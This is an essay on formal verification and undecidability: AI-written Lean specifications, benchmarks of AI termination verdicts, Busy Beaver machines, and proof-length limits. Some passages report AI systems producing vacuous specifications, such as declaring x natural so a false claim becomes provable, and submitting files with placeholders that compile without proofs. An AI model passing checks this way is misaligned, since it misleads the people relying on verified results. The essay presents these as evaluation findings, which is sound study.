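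A person has to answer the first question. An expert can usually do this easily when the statement is short and its terms come from Mathlib, Lean's carefully checked library. It is harder when the AI has also written the definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

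Buzzard says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. A faulty definition that added something extra to the list might go undetected if the theorem requires only that every simple group be on it.

A formal statement sometimes covers less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code establishes only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but readers could easily assume so when told that a paper "comes with Lean code".

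The misstated Fermat theorem is fairly harmless because nobody can prove it. A misstatement that turns a false claim into a true one is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement is true because it applies to no case, and a prover can prove it. The equivalent in software is a precondition that no input satisfies, which makes every program correct under that specification.

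### Proofs about a model of the code

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and security audits. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize a software toolkit in Lean and in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding more, but they deny that it shows the code is correct.

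Part of their reason is that when an AI reads a program and writes a formal model of it, any proof applies only to the model. The model may omit an error in the program or assume that something never happens, and the proof will still succeed. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude essentially returned the published description of the general algorithm that Etcd uses, which reflected little of Etcd's own code. Models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax in that test but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

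Developers can close this gap by translating the code mechanically with verified rules, or by writing it from the start in a language such as Dafny, where the proof is about the program itself. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two agree. None of these methods shows that the specification expresses what people want. The company has a commercial interest in experts being needed, but tests of AI-written specifications give its argument some support.

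### How well AI systems write specifications

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) conclude from *VeriBench* that formulating theorems is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving them. They gave AI agents Python programs with short descriptions and tests, and the agents had to write a Lean version of each program, state theorems about it and prove them. Lean accepted every file from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and from Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. But Lean also accepts files with placeholders instead of proofs, and Codex had proved only 24% of the theorems it stated and Claude Code 11%. An AI judge rated how well the theorems matched a hidden set curated by people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both agents averaged about 0.10, and no system scored above 0.16.

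The numbers only partly support that conclusion. A similarity rating and a share of proved theorems are on different scales, so 0.10 isn't necessarily worse than 24%. The agents also had to guess which properties the curators had chosen, so a true and useful theorem about something else would have scored badly. The judge was Sonnet 4.6, which one of the agents also used. A different AI judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61, but only at about 0.38 when the comparison used rankings.

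*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems, each starting from a description in English. The model must write a specification that matches a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), only CLEVER and a similar benchmark, VERINA, cover the whole path from description to verified program in Lean, and both score the specification inside Lean.

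Miranda and colleagues report that early models fully solved 1 of the 161 problems in CLEVER, but that by 2026 Claude Code scored close to the maximum when it could use the compiler's error messages. This suggests that current systems can formalize a short, clearly described task, which counts against any claim that AI cannot write specifications.

However, matching a reference specification is good evidence only if the reference is correct. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found defects in 18 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications and 16 of VERINA's 189. About one in ten of these specifications was wrong, even though the problems were small and specialists had prepared them for publication. *WybeCoder* (2026), another project on verified code, also had to repair CLEVER specifications that no program could meet.

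Results are weaker when the task is harder or nobody supplies a reference. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a study in which some AI-written specifications for Verus omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) used 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python to test systems that write their own specifications. Checking the code against those specifications missed some failures, and repairing the code was of limited use when the specification was inadequate.

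### Checking a specification

The quickest way to find mistakes in a specification is to try it on examples. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* did this with each benchmark's own test cases, checking whether the precondition allows the input, whether the postcondition accepts the expected output, and whether it accepts any other output. For the input 3, 1, 3, the specification "in ascending order" fails the last check because it accepts the empty list. This method exposed 13 of the VERINA defects in nine minutes, whereas using an AI prover to look for them took about eight hours. The last check is useful only for tasks with a single right answer, and examples cannot expose a mistake about a case they don't cover.

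A proof that the specification can be met shows that some input satisfies the precondition and that every permitted input has an acceptable output. Requiring such a proof would have caught the impossible assumption 3^x = 5 and the "strictly ascending" sorting specification. It would not have caught "in ascending order", which is too easy to meet.

McCarthy recommends redundant specifications. Two people or two AI systems can formalize the same request separately, and a prover can try to show that the two specifications are equivalent. If they aren't, the prover may find an input on which they differ, and someone can ask the user about it. If both authors misread the request in the same way, the specifications will match and both will be wrong. This is more likely when both authors are copies of one AI model.

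The people who need the software can check the specification against what they want, to the extent that they understand the formal text. Two conditions about sorting are easy to review, but few people could spot a subtle error in 5,600 lines of definitions.

All these remedies find errors, but none can certify that a specification matches an unstated intention. Suppose two managers each ask for a program that sorts employees by age. They give the same description and examples, and they answer every question identically. One assumes that employees of the same age will stay in alphabetical order, and the other assumes that the longest-serving will come first. Any checking procedure receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same verdict on any proposed specification. No specification matches both intentions, so if the procedure certifies one, it is wrong about at least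 one manager. This limit is separate from the halting problem, and greater intelligence wouldn't help a checker that had only the managers' words to go on.

An AI can still narrow the gap by asking about ties before it writes anything, and a capable one may think of many questions that a human programmer would miss. Each answer makes part of the intention explicit, so the specification can include it. But the managers can answer only about cases that someone raises, and they may have had no preference about some of those until they were asked.

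## Whether real programs fall among the undecidable cases

Views of what undecidability means for AI differ first on how often hard cases occur. No single program is undecidable on its own, so a hard case is one that the available methods fail to settle, or that a given proof system cannot settle. Termination is a convenient property for measuring how often verifiers fail because everyone agrees on what it means for a program to stop, whereas two managers may disagree about how a program should order employees of the same age.

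### How termination provers work

In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) complain that the halting theorem implies that nobody can always prove termination, but many people take it to mean that nobody can ever prove it. A termination prover is a sound tool that may answer "unknown", and it is useful if it does so rarely enough.

The classic method is the one that proved the division program total, where r falls at every pass and cannot go below 0. The right quantity is often less obvious, as in this example, where `input()` stands for any number a user might type:

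```
x := input()
y := input()
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    if input() = 1 then
        x := x − 1
        y := y + 1
    else
        y := y − 1
```

The value of 2x + y falls on every pass, although neither x nor y does. The first branch changes it to 2(x − 1) + (y + 1), which is 2x + y − 1, and the second branch also lowers it by 1. The hard part is finding 2x + y, which is easy to check once somebody has suggested it.

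If `y := y + 1` is replaced with `y := input()`, the user can make y as large as they like whenever x falls, so no whole-number formula will fall at every pass. The loop still always ends. Cook and colleagues prove this with a weaker condition that uses x and y separately. It requires that over any series of one or more consecutive passes, x or y ends lower than it started. If any of those passes took the first branch, x is lower, because nothing raises it. Otherwise, every pass lowered y and left x unchanged.

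To see why this is enough, we can suppose that the loop runs forever and label each pair of moments "x" or "y" according to which variable fell between them. By Ramsey's theorem, from combinatorics, there is an infinite set of moments in which every pair has the same label. The variable with that label would then fall forever at those moments while staying above 0, which is impossible for a whole number.

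The condition has to cover any number of passes, because a program can lower one of the variables on every pass and still run forever. Suppose the second branch also sets x to a number from the user. Starting from x = 5 and y = 5, the first branch lowers x to 4 and the user sets y to 6. On the next pass, the second branch lowers y to 5 and the user sets x to 5. Both variables are back at their starting values, so the program can repeat these two passes forever.

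This method lets a prover collect the quantities one at a time. It might start by guessing that x always falls, then use an ordinary verifier to look for a run in which it doesn't. The verifier returns a run through the second branch. If that run could repeat forever, the prover has found a real bug. Here it can't, because y falls each time, so the prover adds "or y falls" to its guess and checks again.

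*Termination Proofs for Systems Code* describes an earlier prover by the same researchers that could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines. They tried it on device drivers. By 2011 the limit for such tools was around 30,000 lines of simple systems code. The tools also had other weaknesses. Most, for example, treated the product of two variables as if it could be any number. That is sound, but it meant they returned "unknown" for programs whose termination depends on the product.

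### The software verification competition

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests such tools every year. In 2026, PROTON came first for termination, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that each tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. AProVE scored 2,077 of a possible 3,734 points on the termination category's 2,146 C programs.

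The scoring discourages guessing. A tool gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program always terminates, and 1 point for correctly reporting that it might not, provided that another tool confirms the evidence. "Unknown" scores 0. A tool loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting that a program always terminates when it can run forever. Answering "terminates" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%.

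The evidence for non-termination, called a witness, is a graph that describes a path into a loop and around it forever. A validator checks that the program can follow that path. The competition doesn't yet count witnesses for termination, because few validators can handle them, so a tool can earn its 2 points with the right verdict alone. This matters when comparing provers with language models, which can give the right verdict without a proof.

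### Language models on the same programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. About 65.6% of the programs terminate on every input. A model that always answered "terminates" would be right about those but would score around −22,600 before the competition's category weights are applied.

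The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. One used a single answer chosen at random. The other used ten answers and counted the verdict as "unknown" if any two disagreed about whether the program terminates.

| Model | One answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
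| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. In the 2025 competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third with ten answers per program, but both would have finished behind UAutomizer with one. The improvement comes from changing uncertain verdicts to "unknown", which happened for only 3% of programs with GPT-5 and 8% with Claude. Ten runs of a large model also use far more computing power than the competition allows its entrants, and Sultan and colleagues do not claim that the two are comparable.

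None of the models had special training or tools for the task, so these are strong results. The models are from 2025, and newer ones can probably do better.

The models were much worse at giving evidence. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program might not terminate, its witness passed validation only 41.4% of the time, and Claude's passed 40.7% of the time. Most of the rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs that described something the program couldn't do. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the researchers used one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it. The witness format is also awkward. In a test on 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude instead had to write a logical condition for the inputs that make them do so, such as "x < 0 and y = 0". Its first attempt was exactly right 87% of the time, but only 77%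 of the time on 40 programs with products and squares.

Scores also declined as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 correctly classified as terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those it wrongly classified as terminating averaged about 13,500. It failed on 15% of the programs in one large multi-threaded group, where several parts of a program run at once, but on almost none of those that tested ordinary loops, arrays or recursion. These failures seem to come from size and complexity. If undecidability were the main obstacle, there would be no particular reason to expect more failures on long or multi-threaded programs, since a very short program can be as hard as any.

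Some of the models' success may come from memorization, since the programs and their expected results are in a public repository. Sultan and colleagues think this unlikely, because scores fell as programs got longer and the models could describe non-termination in a format that isn't available online. They also report that renaming functions and variables made no difference, but they tested this on a different set of programs. This evidence doesn't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

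PROTON's win needs a similar qualification, because its "terminates" verdicts aren't necessarily proofs. According to Sultan and colleagues, the tool detects non-termination by a sound method but falls back on what they call high-confidence checks for termination.

The competition can't show how often hard cases occur in ordinary software, because every task comes with an expected result. A program can't become a task if nobody has been able to settle whether it terminates. The organizers also let participants challenge results they think are wrong, which makes the benchmark more reliable but filters it further. High scores therefore show only that tools and models can settle most programs that somebody has already settled. This is still useful to know, since much of the code people write resembles those programs.

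### A three-line loop

Some very short programs would have had to stay out of the competition for years. The best-known is this one, which takes a whole number n of at least 1:

```
while n ≠ 1 do
    if n is even then n := n / 2
    else n := 3n + 1
```

Starting from 6, the loop produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 passes and reaches 9,232 on the way. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every starting number. By 2020, computer searches had confirmed this up to 2^68, about 3 × 10^20. No proof was known when Cook and colleagues used the loop as an example in 2011.

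The method of falling quantities is hard to apply to this loop. The number n won't work, because it goes up as well as down. If the conjecture is true, the number of passes remaining is a suitable quantity, but a prover can't use it without first showing that it is always finite, which is the conjecture itself. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all problems of this general type, where the next value depends on the remainder after dividing by some fixed number. His result leaves open whether the Collatz conjecture itself has a proof.

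### Every machine with five states

A large online collaboration, bbchallenge, set out to determine which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when they start on a blank tape. There are finitely many such machines, and the project considered all of them, so nobody picked the easy cases. It also sought the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. Tibor Radó introduced this maximum in 1962, and it is one version of the Busy Beaver function.

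There are about 17 trillion five-state machines. Many differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the names of their states or instructions they never reach, so the collaboration had to check only 181,385,789 of them. It wrote programs that recognize whole families of machines that run forever. Thirteen machines were not covered by any of these programs and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps, so nobody could have noticed the pattern by running the machine step by step.

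In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys finished a proof in Rocq that the longest run of any five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and halts is 47,176,870 steps. The proof also establishes, for every machine of this size, whether it halts from a blank tape.

The record machine itself turns out to be a relative of the Collatz loop. Its steps amount to a calculation on a number x that starts at 0:

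- If x is divisible by 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3.
- If x leaves remainder 1, replace it with (5x + 22)/3.
- If x leaves remainder 2, halt.

The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last leaves a remainder of 2. This isn't obvious from the rule, and the only known way to find out is to do the calculation.

The collaboration has been unable to determine whether a six-state machine of this kind, which its contributors named Antihydra, ever halts. The machine keeps two numbers, starting with a = 8 and b = 0. At each round, if a is even, it multiplies a by 3/2 and adds 2 to b. If a is odd, it replaces a with (3a − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from b, or halts if b is already 0. Antihydra therefore halts only if, at some point, a has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even.

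That is very unlikely. If odd and even values came up at random with equal probability, b would grow by one half per round on average. The chance that b ever drops by 1 from its present value would be about 0.618, the solution of p = 1/2 + p³/2 between 0 and 1. Once b reached 1,000, the machine would have to make 1,001 such drops to halt, with a probability of about 1 in 10^209. But a fixed rule determines the values, and when the contributors found the machine in 2024, nobody knew how to prove that odd values never outnumber even ones by enough to make it halt.

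By mid-2025, only a few thousand of the roughly 6 × 10^16 six-state machines were still unresolved. The exact proportion isn't very informative, since most machines this small do nothing interesting. But the search shows that it takes little to get from programs that a computer can classify by the million to a problem in number theory.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a program

A program may be unresolved only because no one has found a proof yet. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. This conjecture from 1859 concerns where a certain function equals zero and has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. A machine can test the hypothesis because it is equivalent to statements that a computer can check for one whole number after another.

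Jeffrey Lagarias published a particularly simple one in 2002. Add up all the divisors of n, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the sum of the divisors is at most

H + e^H · ln(H).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A program that tried every n in turn and stopped at the first one whose divisors add up to more than the limit would run forever if the hypothesis is true and stop if it is false.

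For years nobody could tell whether the 744-state machine would halt or run forever, or, if it ran forever, whether the usual axioms were enough to prove it.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The machine therefore never halts.

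The proof has 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had reviewed earlier. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved sound, assuming set theory. The certification covers only the theorem. To apply the theorem to the machine, one also has to know that the machine tests the hypothesis, which is a claim about a program.

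The case gives some support to both sides. A program that looked hopeless turned out to be provable, and an AI helped find the proof. But the program fits in a few pages, and settling it took one of the largest formal proofs ever made, which nobody could have predicted from the program's size.

For some Turing machines, it is impossible to prove what the machine will do from the usual axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC. Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit example in 2016. It had 7,910 states, and a later one by Matthew House has 493.

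Machines like House's also limit which Busy Beaver values ZFC can prove. Suppose ZFC could prove that the longest halting run of any 493-state machine takes exactly N steps. It could then also prove that House's machine never halts, by simulating the machine for N steps and showing that it is still running. ZFC cannot prove that House's machine never halts, so it cannot prove the value of N either. A proof does exist for five states, so the usual axioms stop being enough somewhere between 5 and 493 states. The exact point may be well below 493, which is only the size of the smallest such machine anyone has built so far.

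Antihydra is more troubling than these larger machines in one respect, because it turned up in a list of all small machines and nobody designed it.

### Almost all programs

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for a certain kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs. The share of n-state machines it settles approaches 100% as n grows. This seems to show that hard cases are rare.

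Some Turing machines have a tape with a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation breaks off. As long as a randomly chosen machine keeps entering new states, each instruction is new, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. This is a random walk, and a random walk that starts beside an edge will eventually cross it. If the machine has many states, the head will usually fall off before the machine repeats a state.

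For a random machine with a million states, the chance that the head is still on the tape after 100 moves is about 8%. The chance that the machine has repeated a state by then is at most about 0.5%, and the chance that it has reached the halting state is far smaller. More than 91% of all million-state machines therefore crash within 100 steps. The algorithm runs a machine until it stops or repeats a state, and gives an answer only if the machine stops.

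The result depends heavily on how one counts programs. Suppose a programming language uses the symbol # to begin a comment that runs to the end of the text. Suppose also that a sound halting checker for this language always answered, and that its share of "unknown" answers fell towards zero as texts got longer. For any program p, the texts that start with p followed by # make up the same small share of all texts at every length that fits them. Once the share of "unknown" answers fell below this, the checker would have to settle at least one of these texts. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the checker's answer would also be right for p. Trying longer and longer comments would then decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

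The trick fails for Hamkins and Miasnikov's machines. One can add unused states to a machine instead of comments, but the number of possible instructions grows with the number of states, so the share of machines that contain a given small machine approaches zero as states are added.

Even in this model, the theorem applies to little of the software that anyone would want. The algorithm gives no answer once a machine has entered the same state twice, as happens when a program goes round a loop twice. It would give an answer for millions of random machines that crash almost immediately, but none for Hoare's division program if the quotient was more than 1 or 2.

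## What a more capable AI gains and what stays out of reach

A method that only waits for programs to crash can't show that Hoare's division program is correct, but Hoare proved that it is with a single invariant. Reasoning about a program can settle questions that running it can't, so an AI that reasons better can verify more software. Whether a capable enough AI could verify all software depends first on whether the AI is still an algorithm.

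### Networks, coins and guesses

A trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers, set by training, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Even if nobody understands what the numbers do, a computer that runs the network is executing an algorithm. The same is true of a thousand networks that check one another's work, so the halting theorem applies in both cases.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but randomness doesn't make the halting problem solvable. Suppose a program that flips coins answered every halting question correctly with a probability of at least 2/3. An ordinary program could imitate it by trying every possible sequence of flips, in order of length, until more than half of the sequences of some length led to the same answer. That answer would be right, because wrong answers never account for more than a third. As Complexity Explorer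 explains, randomness therefore doesn't let a machine compute any new function. The imitation is very slow, and randomness can save a great deal of time, as it did for testing whether a number is prime, but the halting theorem holds no matter how much time a program has.

In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved a more general result in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*. Flipping a coin does not extend what a machine can compute if the probability of heads is a number whose digits an algorithm can compute, such as one half. If the digits are uncomputable, the coin can help. For example, a coin's probability of heads, written in binary, could have a 1 in the nth place exactly when the nth program halts. Anyone could then estimate the digits by flipping the coin often enough. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, describes a machine from the 1956 paper that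 uses 100^s flips to estimate digit number s, so the tenth digit would take 10^20 flips. Nobody knows how to make such a coin or recognize one.

An AI could also answer at once and correct itself later. Asked whether a program halts, it can answer "runs forever", run the program, and change its answer to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) studies procedures like this, which may revise their answer any finite number of times. The drawback, in Putnam's words, is that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". If the AI could always tell when its answer was final, it could solve the halting problem.

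The AI can settle partial correctness the same way, by answering "correct" until a wrong output turns up. It can't settle total correctness with this method. Putnam proved that the method settles exactly those questions that belong to both Σ2 and Π2. Total correctness is one of the hardest questions in Π2 and isn't in Σ2. For example, an AI might answer "correct" each time the program finishes on another input and "incorrect" while it waits for the next. If the program is correct, the AI would keep changing its answer forever.

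A hypercomputer is a hypothetical device that could compute what no Turing machine can. One proposed machine would take half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Its steps would soon have to be shorter than any known physical process. If someone built a hypercomputer, people could confirm its answer that a program halts by running the program, but they would have no general way to confirm its answer that a program never halts.

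Even a working hypercomputer would have a halting problem of its own. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938) introduced machines that can consult an "oracle" for answers they can't compute. According to *Truth and Turing*, he then repeated the argument from his earlier paper to show that these machines can't decide which machines of their own kind halt.

### Proofs with no computable limit on length

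An AI that reasons quickly still has to write its proof down, and for some correct programs even the shortest proof is enormous. Let S be a sound proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The program `slow_start` runs M on w before it sorts. If M halts, S can prove `slow_start` totally correct, because the proof can consist of a record of M's run followed by the proof of `sort`. If M never halts, `slow_start` isn't totally correct, so S has no proof that it is.

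Suppose there were a computable function f such that every program of n symbols that S can prove correct had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. To find out whether M halts on w, we could write out `slow_start`, calculate f for its length, and check whether any text up to that limit is a proof that `slow_start` is correct. M halts on w if there is such a proof and never halts otherwise. This would solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

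There are only finitely many programs of length n, so some maximum proof length is enough for all of those that can be proved correct. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) expresses such a limit with the Busy Beaver function, which no algorithm can compute. An AI that limits itself to a million symbols of proof per line of code, or even 2^n symbols for a program of length n, will therefore give up on some programs that have a proof.

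We lose nothing by giving up a version of `slow_start` that has a very long proof, because M would have to run for a very long time before the sorting began. But fast programs can also have very long proofs, as an example below shows.

### Lemmas, concepts and search

Much of the skill in proving things is finding shorter proofs. If the division program starts with x equal to one trillion and y equal to 1, someone could prove that it ends with q = x by writing out all trillion passes. With the invariant, the proof takes a few lines. At the end r is at least 0 and less than 1, so r = 0 and q = x.

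Lemmas can shorten a proof because an author proves each one once and can use it many times. Logicians have a mechanical method for removing the lemmas from any proof. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) describes how, in the worst case, this turns a proof of n symbols into one whose length exceeds 2^n, 2^(2^n), and any other tower of exponents of fixed height. An AI that thinks of the right lemma may therefore finish a proof that would otherwise be too long to write.

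A new concept can shorten proofs even if it makes nothing new provable. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes, which are collections too large to be sets, to the usual axioms of ZFC. It proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC does, so anyone who trusts ZFC can trust its proofs about sets. Pudlak reports that some of these proofs are shorter than their ZFC counterparts by the same kind of enormous factor.

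Choosing the wrong kind of proof can waste just as much computation. Many automatic solvers rely on resolution, a single rule for combining simple logical statements, and some simple truths have only exponentially long resolution proofs. The standard example is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A cleverer search can't find a short resolution proof of this because none exists, but an AI that isn't limited to resolution can prove it by counting, as a person would.

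*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reproduces a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could completely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms". One would choose an n so large that a longer proof would be of no use to anyone. Gödel thought such a machine was entirely possible.

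The existence of such a machine would imply that P = NP, which means roughly that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Buss argues that no such machine exists because discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together. That premise assumes much of what the argument is meant to show. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found while working with Claude, makes the premise harder to support from experience. But success on one theorem doesn't show that a quick method exists for all of them.

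### Stronger axioms

Gödel's exception for axioms matters because a stronger proof system can shorten proofs in a way that no lemma can. Let K be a number such as 10^(10^100), which is easy to write but far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and consider this program:

```
wary_sort(list):
    n := length of list
    for at most n steps, look for a proof in S of at most
        K symbols that wary_sort sorts every list correctly
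    if the search has found one:
        return sort(list) with an extra 0 at the end
    else:
        return sort(list)
```

If S had such a proof, the program would find it on a long enough list and return a wrong answer, so S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, there is no proof that short, and the program sorts every list correctly. S can prove this too, by checking that no text of up to K symbols is such a proof. But this proof of correctness has more than K symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down.

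The proof that `wary_sort` never fails fits in a paragraph if we add the soundness of S as an axiom. If `wary_sort` ever failed, it would have found a proof in S that it never fails. By the new axiom, that proof would be correct, which is a contradiction. So an AI that accepts this axiom can verify a short, fast program that it could never verify in S alone.

Gödel announced the general result, known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936. It compares proof lengths in systems of arithmetic at different levels. At the lowest level, statements are about whole numbers. At the next they can also be about sets of whole numbers, then about sets of those sets, and so on. In the version that Fuchino translates, for every function φ computable in the lower system, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof in that system is longer than φ(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the statement's shortest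 proof in the higher system. For example, φ(ℓ) could be 2^ℓ or a tower of ℓ exponents.

Gödel measured the length of a proof in lines, and he published no proof of his result. Other logicians later proved the version that measures length in symbols, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version.

It is less clear how much this matters outside logic. The statements known to need such long proofs in a strong system are artificial, like `wary_sort`. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that showing the same for a natural theorem seemed a very distant goal. An AI that works on payroll software may never encounter a program whose correctness proof needs stronger axioms.

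### Why trust has to come from outside

Adding an axiom that S is sound or consistent gives a stronger system, and the consistency of that system can be added as the next axiom. In a 1938 paper, Turing asked how far one could get by repeating this step. Stage 0 is S, stage 1 adds the axiom that stage 0 is consistent, and so on through all the whole numbers. Stage ω combines the axioms of all those stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent.

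Turing proved that every true Π1 statement has a proof at some version of stage ω + 1. Partial correctness is Π1, so every partially correct program has a proof somewhere in these sequences. The versions differ in how they describe the axioms of stage ω, and Turing's proof uses a strange description chosen for each statement, so the theorem is not a way around incompleteness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the same trick works in a single step. Take an M that never halts on w, and describe a list of axioms as follows:

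> All the axioms of S, and also 0 = 1 if M ever halts on w.

Since M never halts, this list contains exactly the axioms of S. We can add the axiom that the list is consistent. If M halted, the list would include 0 = 1 and be inconsistent, so M never halts and `late_error` is correct. This proof is short and valid, but to know that the new axiom is true, we have to know that 0 = 1 isn't on the list, which means already knowing that M never halts.

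In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the theorem to every true statement of arithmetic, including every true claim that a program is totally correct. Each of his steps adds a stronger axiom, roughly that whatever the previous stage proves is true. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) shows that a sequence of length ω + 1 is always enough for total correctness, but that some true statements of the same form have no proof in any sequence of length ω. The paper also notes that no single sequence that an algorithm can describe proves every true Π1 statement. The sequence therefore has to depend on the statement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognizing a suitable stage is at least as hard as recognizing that the statement is true.

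The old system, S, can't supply the missing assurance because it can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. Turing accepted that using his sequences requires "intuitive judgments".

People trust the usual axioms because they understand what the axioms describe and have found no contradiction in them despite long use. An AI could add to this evidence, for instance by searching hard for contradictions, and might become a better judge of axioms than any person. A proof checker still couldn't confirm the AI's judgment. If an AI reports that it needs a new axiom to verify a program, people should treat the axiom as they would a change to the specification.

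### Computers with finite memory

In principle, the theorem doesn't apply to programs on real computers, because no real computer has unlimited memory. Suppose a program has 1 kilobyte of memory, including everything that records its current position, and reads no input after it starts. Its 8,192 bits can be in 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. If the program is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will run in the same cycle forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the program halts, and can decide whether it is correct by trying every permitted input.

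The diagonal argument fails for 1-kilobyte programs because `contrary` has to contain the halting checker. A checker for every 1-kilobyte program needs so much memory that `contrary` would be larger than 1 kilobyte.

The procedure is useless in practice. A computer running at 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35 steps.

A program's text is usually far shorter than a list of its states, and a clever algorithm might be able to exploit that. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why nobody should expect this to work every time. Consider a program with no loops, no recursion and no data except true and false:

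```
start() = p(true) and p(false)
p(a) = q(a, true) or q(a, false)
q(a, b) = r(a, b, true) and r(a, b, false)
r(a, b, c) = (a or b) and (b or not c)
```

It returns true if for every a there is a b such that, for every c, the last line is true. It evaluates that line at most eight times. With 100 variables instead of three, it could need 2^100 evaluations, about 10^30.

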